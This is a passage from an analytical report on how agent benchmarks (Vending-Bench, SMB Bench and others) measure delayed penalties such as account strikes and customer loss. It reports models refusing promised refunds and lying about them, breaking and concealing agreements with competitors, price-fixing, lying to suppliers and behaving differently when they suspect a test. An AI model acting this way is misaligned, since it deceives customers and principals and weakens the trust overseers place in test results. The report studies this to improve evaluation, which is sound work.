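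Jia and colleagues studied 170 unsafe runs in detail, and in 93 of them the first unsafe step came within the first two turns, so a short run was often enough to catch the fault. Extra turns did not show the fault's later consequences, because each scenario begins afresh. The simulated tools log forbidden actions for the judge, but an agent that wrongly closed one permit doesn't face a more suspicious permit office in the next scenario.

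Much longer tests can have the same limitation. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that tests with a defined goal end once the agent reaches it and grade only the final product, however long the work takes. One of its examples, EdgeBench, gives agents 12 to 72 hours in a single environment. If an agent spends three days writing a program and gets its principal's developer account flagged along the way, a grader who runs only the program won't notice.

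Running a simulated business avoids a fixed finishing point, but the choice of score still matters. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models run a vending business for a simulated year. In a version without incidents such as machine faults, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro ended the year with a profit of $495, but its cumulative profit averaged over every day of the year was −$10 because it had recovered late. In a harder version, Hy3 Preview averaged a profit of $1,555 but completed only one of its five runs. The simulator stopped the others because the model had gone 20 days without a successful order.

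The researchers noticed both problems because they measured what happened during each run as well as how it ended. Tests should likewise measure the penalty record as well as the final balance, because two businesses can finish the year with the same cash while one is a single complaint away from losing its account.

### Agents that remember and worlds that remember

Many recent tests let something carry over from one task to the next, but it is often the agent's own memory rather than something outside the agent, such as a penalty record.

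*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of an agent's memory. The test contains 26 scenarios with 204 episodes in total. Each scenario is a series of sessions, and the software clears the conversation between them. In one version, the agent can use material saved from earlier sessions, such as notes, procedures and files, while in the matching version it can't. The prompt, grader, tools and random seed stay the same, so a difference in score probably comes from the saved material.

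Access to that material raised the average score of each of the seven models tested with an agent program called Hermes, by 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 improved most, from 0.51 to 0.75. But with another program, Agent-Zero, access to memory lowered the average by 0.08.

These results are good evidence that agents can learn from earlier sessions. They don't show whether an agent protects its principal's record, because the test compares agents with and without notes. An agent could remember every instruction its principal gave and still incur a third strike. To measure the effect of strikes, a tester would keep the agent's memory the same and compare runs with and without the penalty record.

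*MC-EvoBench* (2026), a set of 80 tasks in the video game Minecraft, separates the two kinds of persistence. Within a chain of tasks, the agent can keep its inventory, so a tool made in one stage may make the next stage easier. In a transfer test, the world returns to a prescribed state and the agent keeps only what the rules let it save. If the agent can make the tool again, it has retained the knowledge rather than relying on the world's state to preserve the tool in its inventory.

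Mistakes don't necessarily make later tasks harder, even when their effects carry over. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game for agents, production uses up materials, so waste can make later tasks harder. But when an enemy knocks out the agent's character, the damage already done to the enemy can remain when the character returns, which makes the next fight easier. *ASIWorld* therefore treats eventually defeating an enemy as a different achievement from completing a fresh expedition and getting out alive. An agent trained mainly on fights like these might learn to keep trying after a failure, which is a bad habit when it's using an account with one strike left.

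Sometimes changes have to persist between tasks for practical reasons. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) trains agents to operate phones, which take several minutes to reset completely. The software usually just returns the phone to its home screen, so changed files may remain for the next episode. Even a full reset can't undo a social media post. The developers regard these lasting changes as useful practice for real conditions, but they still reset the phones fully from time to time, partly because leftover changes could make some tasks trivial.

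An agent training this way on a live social media account could collect real strikes that would remain after a full reset of the phone. If the reward covered only the current episode, the agent would have no reason to avoid them. The platform might also restrict the account, making later tasks harder, and the agent might not know why because the account would look normal from the home screen.

Most copies of websites built for testing leave out such restrictions. Zhu and Cai observe that these copies omit the people an action affects, changes to terms of service, account recovery and appeals. This is reasonable, because a test on a live platform would be hard to repeat and could harm somebody. But it means the copies lack much of what determines how harmful a mark is. In their review of work up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai found much stronger public evidence that agents can complete limited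 episodes than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months.

Ding and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey. They note that three realistic tests, WorkArena, OSWorld and AppWorld, reset the environment at each task. They also checked a range of tests against six demands, including acting with real side effects and recovering after a bad memory. No widely adopted test they examined met more than five, and recovery was almost entirely missing.

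None of those six demands involves a record that an outside institution keeps about the user, so a test could meet all six and still miss a penalty record. The survey's proposed new test comes closer, because it would include delayed consequences among the events an agent has to handle. The survey also recommends using fixed checks by a program wherever possible, instead of a language model's judgement. A strike count suits this well because a program can read it directly.

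### A test that would work

A suitable test would give the agent a series of tasks on one account, with a record that carries over from each task to the next. Much of what this test needs already exists. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) sends agents streams of requests in 18 changing environments, such as 24 requests for cinema tickets or 32 for carbon credits. A tester could add a rule like OpenTable's to the ticket bookings, so that repeated no-shows closed the customer's account.

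Each run would then be paired with a second run in which the system wipes the record after every task. Both would use the same requests and random events, much as Bansal and colleagues replay days in SMB Bench with the same history and the same later random draws. If the agent takes the same shortcuts whether or not marks stay on the record, the record isn't affecting its choices.

The tester should also vary the starting record. In the three-strike example, the best policy is to take every shortcut on a clean account and none when one more mark would reach the limit. An agent that takes shortcuts equally often in both cases is ignoring the count, and one that never takes them may be following a rule. The tester observes every choice, so either pattern can show up within 20 tasks, even if the account gets no marks.

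The score must include the final state of the record. The table gives average scores over 20 tasks on the three-strike account, without discounting within the run. The last column subtracts the value the account has lost by the end, using the costs calculated earlier.

| Marks at the start | Agent's behaviour | Tasks only | Tasks minus damage to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always careful | 200 | 200 |
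| None | Always takes the shortcut | 220 | 203 |
| None | Takes the shortcut until it has two marks | 220 | 210 |
| Two | Always careful | 200 | 200 |
| Two | Always takes the shortcut | 183 | −150 |

On a clean account, the score for tasks alone doesn't distinguish an agent that stops at two marks from one that never stops, because so few runs reach a third mark. Including the record in the score puts the more cautious agent ahead and removes the incentive to take risks in the last five tasks, since closing the account now lowers the score by 1,000 no matter how late it happens.

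Luck will still affect individual runs. If each shortcut has a 2% chance of bringing a mark, two identical agents can finish with very different records. A simulator that sets this chance can instead subtract the expected penalty for each shortcut from the agent's score. On the last strike, that means subtracting 20 for every shortcut, rather than 1,000 the one time in 50 that it brings a mark. The average score is the same, but scores vary much less.

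Even so, the tester would need many pairs of runs. When Xue and colleagues compared Hermes with their improved version, the average gain from memory rose from 0.13 to 0.15. They did not treat that as a stable improvement, because results varied by more than this between runs.

How the agent learns its strike count also matters. If every task's instructions begin with a notice of two strikes, a capable model may guess that the test is about strikes and behave unusually well. Putting the count on an account page that the agent has to open would be more realistic. In some runs, the tester could add a strike between tasks, as if another agent had caused it, so that a count remembered from last week would be wrong. The tester could then repeat the runs with the current count in the instructions. An agent that becomes careful only when told the count probably hadn't checked it, while one that carries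 on as before knows the count and gives it no weight.

A test that includes expiring penalties needs a simulated calendar. A test of YouTube strikes could jump forward 90 days between two tasks. The final score would have to depend on when each strike expires, because an account with two strikes that expire tomorrow is in a much better position than one with two new strikes.

The hardest part is deciding what the final record is worth. In the example, the rules determine its value, but for a real principal the value depends on future plans, just as a late payment matters little to a household that never borrows. A tester could publish results for several assumed values and report rule violations separately for principals who don't want the agent to accept any strikes.

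The number of marks may not be enough to set that value, either. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of markets in which AI agents sell services, gives each seller a reputation score and a measure of the length of the track record behind it. In one version, misconduct lowers only the score. In another, the seller loses both and has to rebuild them. A test that counted only marks would give a day-old account and a ten-year-old account the same value if both were clean.

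## Vending-Bench: refunds refused in a simulated year of trading

In Vending-Bench, a language model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Customers sometimes complain and ask for their money back, and several models have kept the money. The simulated business may have no reputation to damage, so this doesn't necessarily show an agent harming its principal's reputation to save a few dollars.

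Backlund and Petersson (2025) designed *Vending-Bench* to test whether models could stay coherent over long periods. Each decision is simple, but they found that performance often deteriorated during a run. Petersson's company, Andon Labs, now runs a second version, *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent starts with $500. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks a vending machine and sets the prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and reliable ones may go out of business. A full simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

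The agent's principal is a fictional company called Vendings and Stuff. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, on which it will be "judged solely" at the end of the year. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a similar test, notes that most tests of running a business also rely mainly on the accumulated economic outcome.

### What a refusal costs in the simulator

In Vending-Bench, refusing a refund probably has no effect on later sales. Andon Labs says sales depend on "factors such as day of the week, season, weather, and price". It mentions refunds elsewhere, as a costly demand that unhappy customers can make at any time. The words "such as" mean the list may be incomplete, but Andon Labs would probably have mentioned a penalty for treating customers badly.

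新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that one model, Claude Fable 5.2, recalled during its run that the original paper gave each product a price elasticity (how strongly demand responds to price), a reference price and a base level of sales. None of these values depends on how the business has treated its customers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that customers almost always choose the cheapest options in the Arena, a version in which several agents compete at the same location.

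If so, a mark costs the agent nothing, and refusing a $2.50 refund leaves it $2.50 better off. But a real machine has regular customers. Suppose one of them buys a snack every week, which brings in $1 of profit, and never returns after a refusal. By the third week, the owner has lost more profit than the refund would have cost. (These figures are invented.) The customer may also post a review that puts people off Vendings and Stuff's machines in other places, which the agent's score doesn't cover.

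Even if the simulator had regular customers, the end of the year would distort the agent's choices, as the last few tasks did on the three-strike account, because "unrealized potential profits" don't count under the instructions. With two weeks left, refusing that $2.50 refund would cost the agent only $2 of profit within the year.

The simulator does penalize one kind of repeated fault, by ending the run early if the agent runs out of money and fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten consecutive days. Neglecting customers apparently does not end the run.

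### Claude Opus 4.6's unpaid refund

In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had just released, promised a customer a refund, noted that not paying could lead to bad reviews, and didn't pay. At the end of the year the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models. Those savings are a small part of the $8,018 that Opus 4.6 averages on the leaderboard for agents running alone.

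The remark about reviews is the best evidence that a model saw possible harm to its principal's reputation and accepted it. It doesn't show how much harm the model expected. An agent that expected a bad review to lose the company 50 cents would have been right, at least financially, to refuse a refund larger than that. By the time Opus 4.6 praised the strategy, it had also been selling for a year, presumably with no sign that refusals had driven customers away.

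Breaking the promise is harder to excuse, because refusing openly would have saved the same amount. The promise gained the company little, though it may have prevented an angry email.

### The July competition

In July 2026 Andon Labs ran six Arena games between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a third model, Kimi K3. Opus 5's refund approval rate fell to 10%, while GPT-5.6 Sol approved 71%. Over the six games Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in total and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

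GPT-5.6 Sol still finished first, with about $7,400 on average, against about $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Andon Labs estimated that Opus 5 gained at most about $424 a game by refusing refunds, or 6% of its final balance. The gain may have been much smaller, since GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds cost it only about $109 a game, although Opus 5 may have received more complaints or larger ones.

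Press reports sometimes confuse Arena results with those of agents running alone. TechRepublic reported Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 as the result of a competition, but it is the model's solo average. The mistake matters because Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran alone but lost to it in the Arena, where Andon Labs compared their refunds. The table lists solo and Arena balances separately. It includes three models that competed against one another in September, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

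| Model | Average solo balance | Average Arena balance | Arena games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000 | July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400 | July |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | September |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | September |

Arena balances depend on the competitors, so the July and September figures aren't comparable with each other.

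In one July game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens (the units of text a model processes) because there was no clear penalty. The agents could report problems to management by email, but every report got the same automatic reply saying it "may or may not be acted upon", and management never intervened. Opus 5 was probably right that the simulator had no clear penalty. But an agent in a real shop might reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, because it wouldn't hear from customers who were refused refunds and quietly went elsewhere.

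Other agents in the Arena can react to bad treatment, even if customers don't. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with competitors, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi K3's prices. Opus 5 stood to gain from secrecy, since a competitor that knew about the breach could have cut its own prices in response.

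### Models that behaved differently

An agent can score well without refusing refunds. In an earlier comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. Opus 4.7 paid none and GPT-5.5 paid them all, yet GPT-5.5 made more money in the Arena.

Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, was more honest than the Claude models before it. Andon Labs had caught recent Claude models lying about paying refunds but found no case of Opus 4.8 doing so, though it still took part in price-fixing. It also earned much less than Opus 4.7. Honesty about refunds can explain little of that gap, because Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, paid honest suppliers about twice as much and often left its machine mostly empty. In a conference talk, *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) offered another explanation, that Anthropic had removed part of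 the model's training meant to develop business skills.

When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, the reason seemed to be concern about the consequences. In one case it turned down a price-fixing deal as risky and "probably against the rules". It also speculated about punishments the simulator might contain. A model that behaves well for this reason might pay refunds while a penalty seems possible and stop once it is clear that none exists.

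In the September results, Opus 5.5 considered colluding with competitors about 30 times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. But Opus 5.5 still refused customers refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. Andon Labs also caught GPT-6 Sol selling stock it had promised to withdraw. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers too, which Andon Labs had never seen a GPT model do. GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest solo average at $15,515, never lied. Improvement in one kind of conduct evidently doesn't guarantee improvement in another, so a company that wants an agent to handle refunds should test it on refunds.

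### Did the agents undervalue reputation?

The agents may have given too little weight to their principal's reputation. They were managing a shop under a company's name, and customers with faulty goods were asking for small refunds. A sensible manager would have paid most of them, and the July figures suggest that this would have cost Opus 5 at most a few hundred dollars a year. Opus 4.6 even identified bad reviews as a risk.

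The other reading is that the agents understood the test. Their score was the bank balance, which was higher when they didn't pay refunds, and nothing they did to customers seems to have lowered it later. On this view, the agents had no reason to protect the company's reputation, because damaging it didn't affect their score.

The second reading fits Opus 5 better, because it gave the lack of a penalty as its reason. The case of Opus 4.6 is less clear, because it mentioned a penalty that the simulator probably doesn't contain. It either hadn't worked out how sales were calculated or was listing the risk out of habit. Neither model's conduct is good evidence of how it would treat customers whose future purchases counted towards its score.

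The wording of the instructions makes the first reading harder to defend. "Whatever it takes" sounds like permission, and "judged solely" implies that the agent's principal values nothing else. Petersson answers that the instructions don't include a request for misconduct and that the test only creates incentives like those in real life, where someone who gets away with tax fraud also ends up with more money. The results from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are a stronger answer, since both models paid most or all refunds and still did well.

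But a model may pay refunds because customers with faulty goods deserve their money back, which is a good reason even if none of them ever buy again. The refund rate therefore can't show whether an agent is being fair to customers or protecting its principal's reputation and future sales.

Real owners also give agents narrow targets and assume that ordinary standards still apply. TechRepublic recommends writing those standards into the instructions, including a rule against refusing valid refunds. Andon Labs could run the same models with and without such a rule. If the rule stopped the refusals, the models had probably taken the original wording as permission.

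### Agents that know it is a test

The models may also behave differently because they know the customers aren't real. Claude Fable 5 thought it could reasonably skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Petersson acknowledged that this makes the results ambiguous, because they may show only what a model does when it believes nobody can get hurt.

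By November the problem was worse. Fable 5.2 suspected throughout its simulated year that it was in a test. 新智元 reports that it treated customers' complaints as exam questions and a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, and that it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It finished twelfth. Its suspicions were partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers and unexpected refund demands. A model that remembers how the simulator calculates sales also doesn't need to guess whether bad reviews will hurt them.

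Awareness of being tested can push behaviour in either direction. Fable 5 used it as an excuse not to pay, while it made Opus 4.8 worry about hidden punishments. In its published guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In Anthropic's own audits, this awareness influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. But cheema found almost no estimate of how it changes what the model does.

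Petersson tells people who find the results harmless that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business. People can usually tell a video game from real life, but a model that wrongly decides its customers are simulated could refuse refunds to real ones.

Andon Labs also runs real shops, and Petersson described a way to use them for testing. The team copies an agent's working environment, including its accumulated history, and simulates everything that happens after the copy. He reported that agents showed far fewer signs of suspecting a simulation, especially in the first few turns. The team also used this method to test agents running a radio station. It replayed a listener's request for a song associated with Nazi marches, with 25 trials for each model. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of trials, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did.

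The team could replay a refund request in the same way, starting from the history of a real shop. That would reduce the suspicion, but the test could show whether an agent values its principal's reputation only if the simulated customers also bought less after a refusal.

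## SMB Bench: measuring and training responses to delayed losses

In SMB Bench, customers who get bad service buy less afterwards, and the lost orders lower the agent's score. A refused refund in Vending-Bench probably had no such effect. In a study published in November 2026, Bansal and colleagues measured how well models respond to these delayed losses, then tried to train one to respond better.

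### How the simulated wholesaler works

The agent spends 90 simulated days buying produce for a wholesaler. The business sells 18 to 20 perishable items to walk-in shoppers and six regular customers, all restaurants or caterers. At 5 a.m. each day, the agent starts a new conversation, in which it sees a summary of the business and the notes it has saved. It can search the sales records, compare suppliers' offers and place orders. Fixed rules then determine the rest of the day.

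If the warehouse can't fill a regular customer's order, the wholesaler pays 5% of the missing goods' value in compensation. The agent can prevent this by switching on protection for that customer. The simulator then buys whatever is missing from a local market at 6 a.m., for about two and a half times the wholesale price.

Suppose, with invented prices, that a wholesaler normally pays $20 for a crate of tomatoes and sells it to a restaurant for $26. Buying the crate locally instead costs about $51, so the wholesaler loses about $25 on the sale. Failing to deliver costs only $1.30 in compensation, so buying locally looks nearly $24 worse that day. But if the restaurant would respond to a missed delivery by ordering four fewer crates later, the wholesaler would lose $24 in future profit, making it slightly cheaper overall to buy locally.

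Each of six businesses comes in three versions. In the normal version, short deliveries don't affect regular customers' later orders. In the customer-loss version, regular customers order less after short deliveries. The supplier-shock version keeps that response and also makes the cheapest supplier unreliable for orders placed from day 21. The agent sees the same information on the first day of all three versions, so it can't tell at the start whether protecting customers from short deliveries will be worthwhile. The normal version also serves as a check, because a model that protects every customer there too may be doing so out of habit.

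The simulator can recreate any morning by repeating the recorded decisions up to that day. Researchers can then change one decision and see how the quarter would have gone with the same random events.

The score is the change in the value of the business over the quarter. Near the end, an agent could gain by letting customers down, because most of the lost orders would come after day 90. The score therefore subtracts 30% of the price of the orders that customers are likely to cut over the next 28 days.

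*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had models run a software start-up for 500 days. Unhappy customers damage the company's reputation, as in SMB Bench, but the score is only the cash left at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers by day 420 of its best run and still finished with $11.3 million, the second-highest result of the 16 models. SMB Bench's deduction makes it harder to score well by running a business down like this.

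### Three models ahead of a fixed rule

Bansal and colleagues compared the models with a simple program that follows a fixed rule. It orders enough from the cheapest supplier to meet expected demand plus a small buffer, and buys locally only when the price is close to what the customer pays. The program earned an average of $6,412 a quarter. Across 859 completed runs of 16 models, only three averaged more. The table shows those three, the program and two weaker models.

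| Buyer | All quarters | Normal quarters | Customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| Grok 4.7 | −$4,722 | $5,711 | −$9,939 |

Claude Opus 5.5 earned slightly more than Gemini 4 Carbon in normal quarters but over $10,000 less in the others. The two models would have scored about the same on a test with forgetful customers and a steady supplier. Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the fixed rule comes almost entirely from normal quarters, so its place in the top three is weak evidence that it handles delayed losses well.

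A more elaborate program, which copies the practices of experienced wholesalers, earned $10,795. It protects every customer from the first day and holds enough stock to last until the next delivery. Every model earned over $3,000 less than this program.

### Noticing a loss and acting on it

In 69 of the 323 quarters with customers who reacted, models wrote that their own short deliveries had reduced orders, but they promptly protected everyone in only 12 of those 69. The figure of 69 is probably too low, because most companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning. In 91 cases, two OpenAI models wrote in their notes why they were holding back orders, but the reason never appeared in the summaries.

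Other evidence of the gap doesn't depend on customers' reactions. In 136 cases, a model wrote down how much of a product it expected to sell, and in 107 of those cases it stocked less than 60% of that amount. After seven days without broccoli, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage and planned a modest increase, then ran out on nine of the next ten days.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote themselves 50 notes to order more stock after a shortage, but raised their orders in only eight of those cases. When Bansal and colleagues replayed the episodes with the extra orders, the value of the business rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

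A mid-quarter change of course can also be mistaken for a response to customers. Models made a broad change to customer protection partway through 20% of quarters with reactive customers, but also in 11% of normal quarters, so more than half of the changes might have happened anyway. Claude Fable 5.1 extended protection by 13 percentage points between day 14 and day 88 of quarters with reactive customers, and by 26 points in normal ones. Of the 15 models with suitable data, none showed a clearly larger increase when customers were reactive. Some had little room for an increase. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, was already protecting everyone by day 14 in both kinds of quarter.

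In both the normal and customer-loss versions of one business, Grok 4.7 saw no evidence that short deliveries reduced orders and decided to leave protection off "until demand destruction is observed". This was right in the normal version, but in the customer-loss version the unprotected customers' orders fell to between 11% and 20% of their usual volume. Grok's notes on the last day still listed customers' sensitivity to short deliveries as unverified. In 26 other runs, Grok did connect short deliveries with lost orders, but it didn't act promptly.

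One run by Gemini 4 Argon went much better. It protected two customers on day 2. On day 10, it noticed that those two were ordering as much as before, while the other four had cut their orders by about half, and it protected those four that morning. The comparison ruled out a general fall in demand, which Claude Opus 5.5 had wrongly blamed in another run. Grok had no such comparison because it left protection off.

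Argon was less reliable at keeping what it learned. An agent that starts a new conversation each morning may have to rediscover anything it didn't write down. The simulator rejected any note longer than 4,000 bytes, and Argon often failed to save the text again in smaller pieces. In 15 of its 54 runs, it went at least 40 days without saving a note, and it scored far below its average in those runs.

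Models seem to notice outside problems more easily than losses they cause themselves. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), four models each managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks. They named 84% to 88% of hidden problems such as port congestion, usually within a week, but two of the four finished with higher costs than a rule that used none of the warning signs. The comparison with SMB Bench is loose, because the models in *STOCKTAKE* had to explain their view of the situation every week and their instructions described the kinds of trouble to expect.

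*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a simulated supermarket, where buying from poor suppliers leads to returns and bad reviews later. GPT-5.5 checked all the important kinds of evidence before 97% of its orders and price changes. Yet across all the models' runs, agents chose the cheapest supplier 55.6% of the time and the best one only 21.5%. Agents could see prices immediately but had to infer quality from returns and reviews.

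### Training from archived mornings

Bansal and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights are publicly available, on four of the businesses in SMB Bench. They used the fifth to choose instructions and methods, and kept the sixth for a final test.

An early training attempt rewarded single decisions about restocking onions. The rewards rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell. Onions share delivery trucks, storage and cash with everything else the business sells, and the reward for a single onion order left out its effects on those other products.

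Copying successful buyers also went badly. The researchers trained an older model, Qwen3.6-35B, on 65,235 recorded actions from 44 highly profitable runs. It got better at predicting the recorded actions, but when it took control of 24 simulated quarters on day 60, 17 ended early. Eleven ended because the model wrote a command the simulator couldn't read, four because it broke other rules for using the tools, and two because it produced too much text. None of the 24 beat the original run.

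These failures are weak evidence about the model's commercial judgement. In the seven quarters it completed, it earned $1,284 more on average than the same model without the training, though the standard error, a measure of how much chance affects an estimate, was $1,763. The recordings included the successful models' actions but not their private reasoning, and those models worked in many small steps. GPT-6 Astra responded about 26 times a day, compared with seven for Qwen3.8, so a model that copied this style had many more chances to make a fatal typing error.

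The method that the researchers settled on lets the model make its own decisions from a situation that another model had reached:

1. Choose a morning between day 60 and day 85 from an archived run.
2. Recreate the business as it stood that morning, including any harm already done to customers.
3. Let Qwen3.8 play out the rest of the quarter four times.
4. Give each attempt a reward R of 1 if it finishes with more profit than the archived run, and 0 if it doesn't or if it crashes.
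5. Make the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in unsuccessful ones less likely.

The strength of the last step depends on how many of the four attempts succeed. Each attempt gets a weight of

A = (R − R̄) / R̄,

where R̄ is the average reward of the four. If one attempt succeeds, R̄ is 0.25, so the winner gets a weight of 3 and each loser gets −1. If two succeed, the weights are 1 and −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from that morning.

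All four attempts start with the same history and face the same later random events, so differences in profit come from what the model does after the restart. This makes credit assignment easier but doesn't identify which decision mattered, because every choice in an attempt gets the same weight.

On one archived morning, day 66 of a customer-loss quarter, only one of the four attempts beat the original result. It switched on protection for every customer on day 82. With barely a week left, the protected orders could bring in little, but the attempt's final deduction for customers' future orders was $226 to $398 smaller than those of the other three. If the score had counted only cash, the model would have had much less reason to protect anyone so late.

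The researchers also tried using profit in dollars as the reward. A crash counted as a loss of about $65,000, which distorted the comparison between attempts. If one attempt crashed and the other three each did $45,000 better than the crash, all three got a strong positive weight, even if they had done worse than the archived run. The share of attempts that reached the end fell from 100% to 69% over four rounds of training. A very large penalty for losing an account could presumably cause the same problem by making any attempt that kept the account look good.

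*SPROUT* (2026) applies a similar idea to software engineering. It saves a copy of the computer's files and the agent's conversation after each step, so that several attempts can continue from the same point. But these copies don't include what a lender or a video platform has recorded about the user. This kind of training would also need a simulated copy of the penalty record.

### The sealed test

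The trained and untrained versions of Qwen3.8 each ran the sixth business for 12 quarters, with the same instructions to protect every customer starting on the first morning. The researchers had worked out this rule from the training businesses, so the comparison tests how well the model sticks to a good rule, not whether it can discover one.

The trained model switched protection off an average of 1.0 times a quarter, compared with 5.8 for the untrained model. It lost more than $10,000 in one of the 12 quarters, while the untrained model did so in three. Its average result improved from a loss of $5,984 to a loss of $4,495. That improvement of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect of training could plausibly be anywhere from about $700 worse to about $3,700 better.

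The published results for each quarter show where the gain came from. The table gives averages over four quarters of each kind.

| Test quarters | Untrained result | Trained result | Untrained short deliveries | Trained short deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −$4,748 | −$3,557 | 14 kg | 1 kg |
| Customer-loss | −$2,641 | −$1,578 | 0 kg | 2 kg |
| Supplier-shock | −$10,564 | −$8,352 | 210 kg | 172 kg |

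In the customer-loss quarters, the instruction alone was enough to get the untrained model to make every delivery in full, so the trained model's improvement of about $1,000 must have come from something else. All the losses above $10,000 came in supplier-shock quarters. In one of those four quarters, the trained model lost about $6,000 more than the untrained one.

A single bad quarter also greatly affected the number of reversals. On days 73 and 74, the untrained model misread a normal onion order as a sign that protection wasn't worth its price and issued 31 commands to switch protection off. If each of these counted as a reversal, that quarter accounts for over two-fifths of the untrained model's total. The quarter ended with a loss of $13,913, including $4,177 for customers' lost future orders.

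On the fifth business, the trained model's average profit was $1,203 higher, but only because one untrained run broke down and was scored at −$25,000. Among completed runs, the untrained model did better by $859. Training probably made the model steadier, since the trained model finished every quarter on both businesses and reversed itself less often. It's much less certain that training made it more profitable.

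*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) reports a clearer gain from training in a simulated clothing shop, where ignored returns lead to fines. Training another Qwen model on five tasks raised its average score on other tasks from 0.136 to 0.373. But the training and test tasks all use the same shop, catalogue and market. The test in SMB Bench was harder because the model had to move to a business it had never run.

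### The price of constant protection

An agent can also spend too much on keeping customers happy. On the fifth business, Bansal and colleagues added two rules to the untrained model's instructions: protect every customer from the first morning, and keep stock below what the shop could sell before it had to cut the price. Average profit rose by $10,616 in customer-loss quarters and fell by $9,346 in normal ones. If these were the only two kinds of quarter, the rules would raise average profit only if at least 47% of quarters were customer-loss quarters.

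Constant protection may not explain all of the loss in normal quarters. In a separate comparison, the researchers kept the stock limit but let the model skip protection when it looked uneconomic. Average profit fell by $8,869 in customer-loss quarters and by $923 in normal ones. Each average comes from only two to four runs, but they suggest that the stock limit caused much of the loss. With less stock in the warehouse, the business had to buy more at the local market.

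The final test supports the same conclusion. The trained model spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency local purchases, against $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra on the same business. It spent about 90% of that money on goods that ordinary suppliers had been offering on credit. It held less than a day's stock on average, although deliveries took 1.3 days. In one quarter, it wrote that a small order was enough because protection would fill the gaps.

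Emergency purchases also need cash. In five of the trained model's 12 quarters, the business at some point couldn't afford the protection it had promised. In the worst quarter, the model paused protection on day 83 when cash ran short, and customers went without 420 kg of goods over the quarter. The program modelled on expert buyers also protected everyone from the first day, but it earned more than any of the AI models. It held more stock, so it needed fewer emergency purchases.

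Deb and Krishnan also found overspending in the importer's business. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised a canal closure that lasted two weeks, but it locked in freight rates for four weeks, paid for air shipments and ordered 80 more units, although 117 were already on the way and the business sold about 20 a week. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in another run. It recognised that a port was congested, stopped ordering by sea, and ended up out of stock for four weeks.

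When it is unclear whether customers react, an agent could look for a less risky way to find out. The agent in the Gemini 4 Argon run found out by losing about half the orders of four customers. Leaving one small customer unprotected would have risked less, though one customer's orders might also fall for unrelated reasons.

### Customers' memories and formal records

SMB Bench covers one simulated trade, and its final test used one business. Bansal and colleagues also chose tasks where ignoring the delayed effect would cause noticeable harm, so the results don't show how often such losses matter in ordinary trading.

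An agent in SMB Bench can't look up a customer's opinion of the business as it could look up a strike count, which could make its job harder than managing a formal penalty record. But it can see orders start to fall within days, which could make the job easier, since a YouTube channel with two strikes may look healthy until the third. Argon's comparison also relied on having six customers. A person has only one record with each lender or platform, so an agent can't protect one copy, neglect another and compare the results.

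Two other simulated shops keep something closer to a formal record. *MerchantBench* (2026) gives the shop a public rating and charges fixed fines, such as 5 yuan for a bad review and 3 for a late shipment. In *E-Commerce Bench*, a shop's reputation score loses up to

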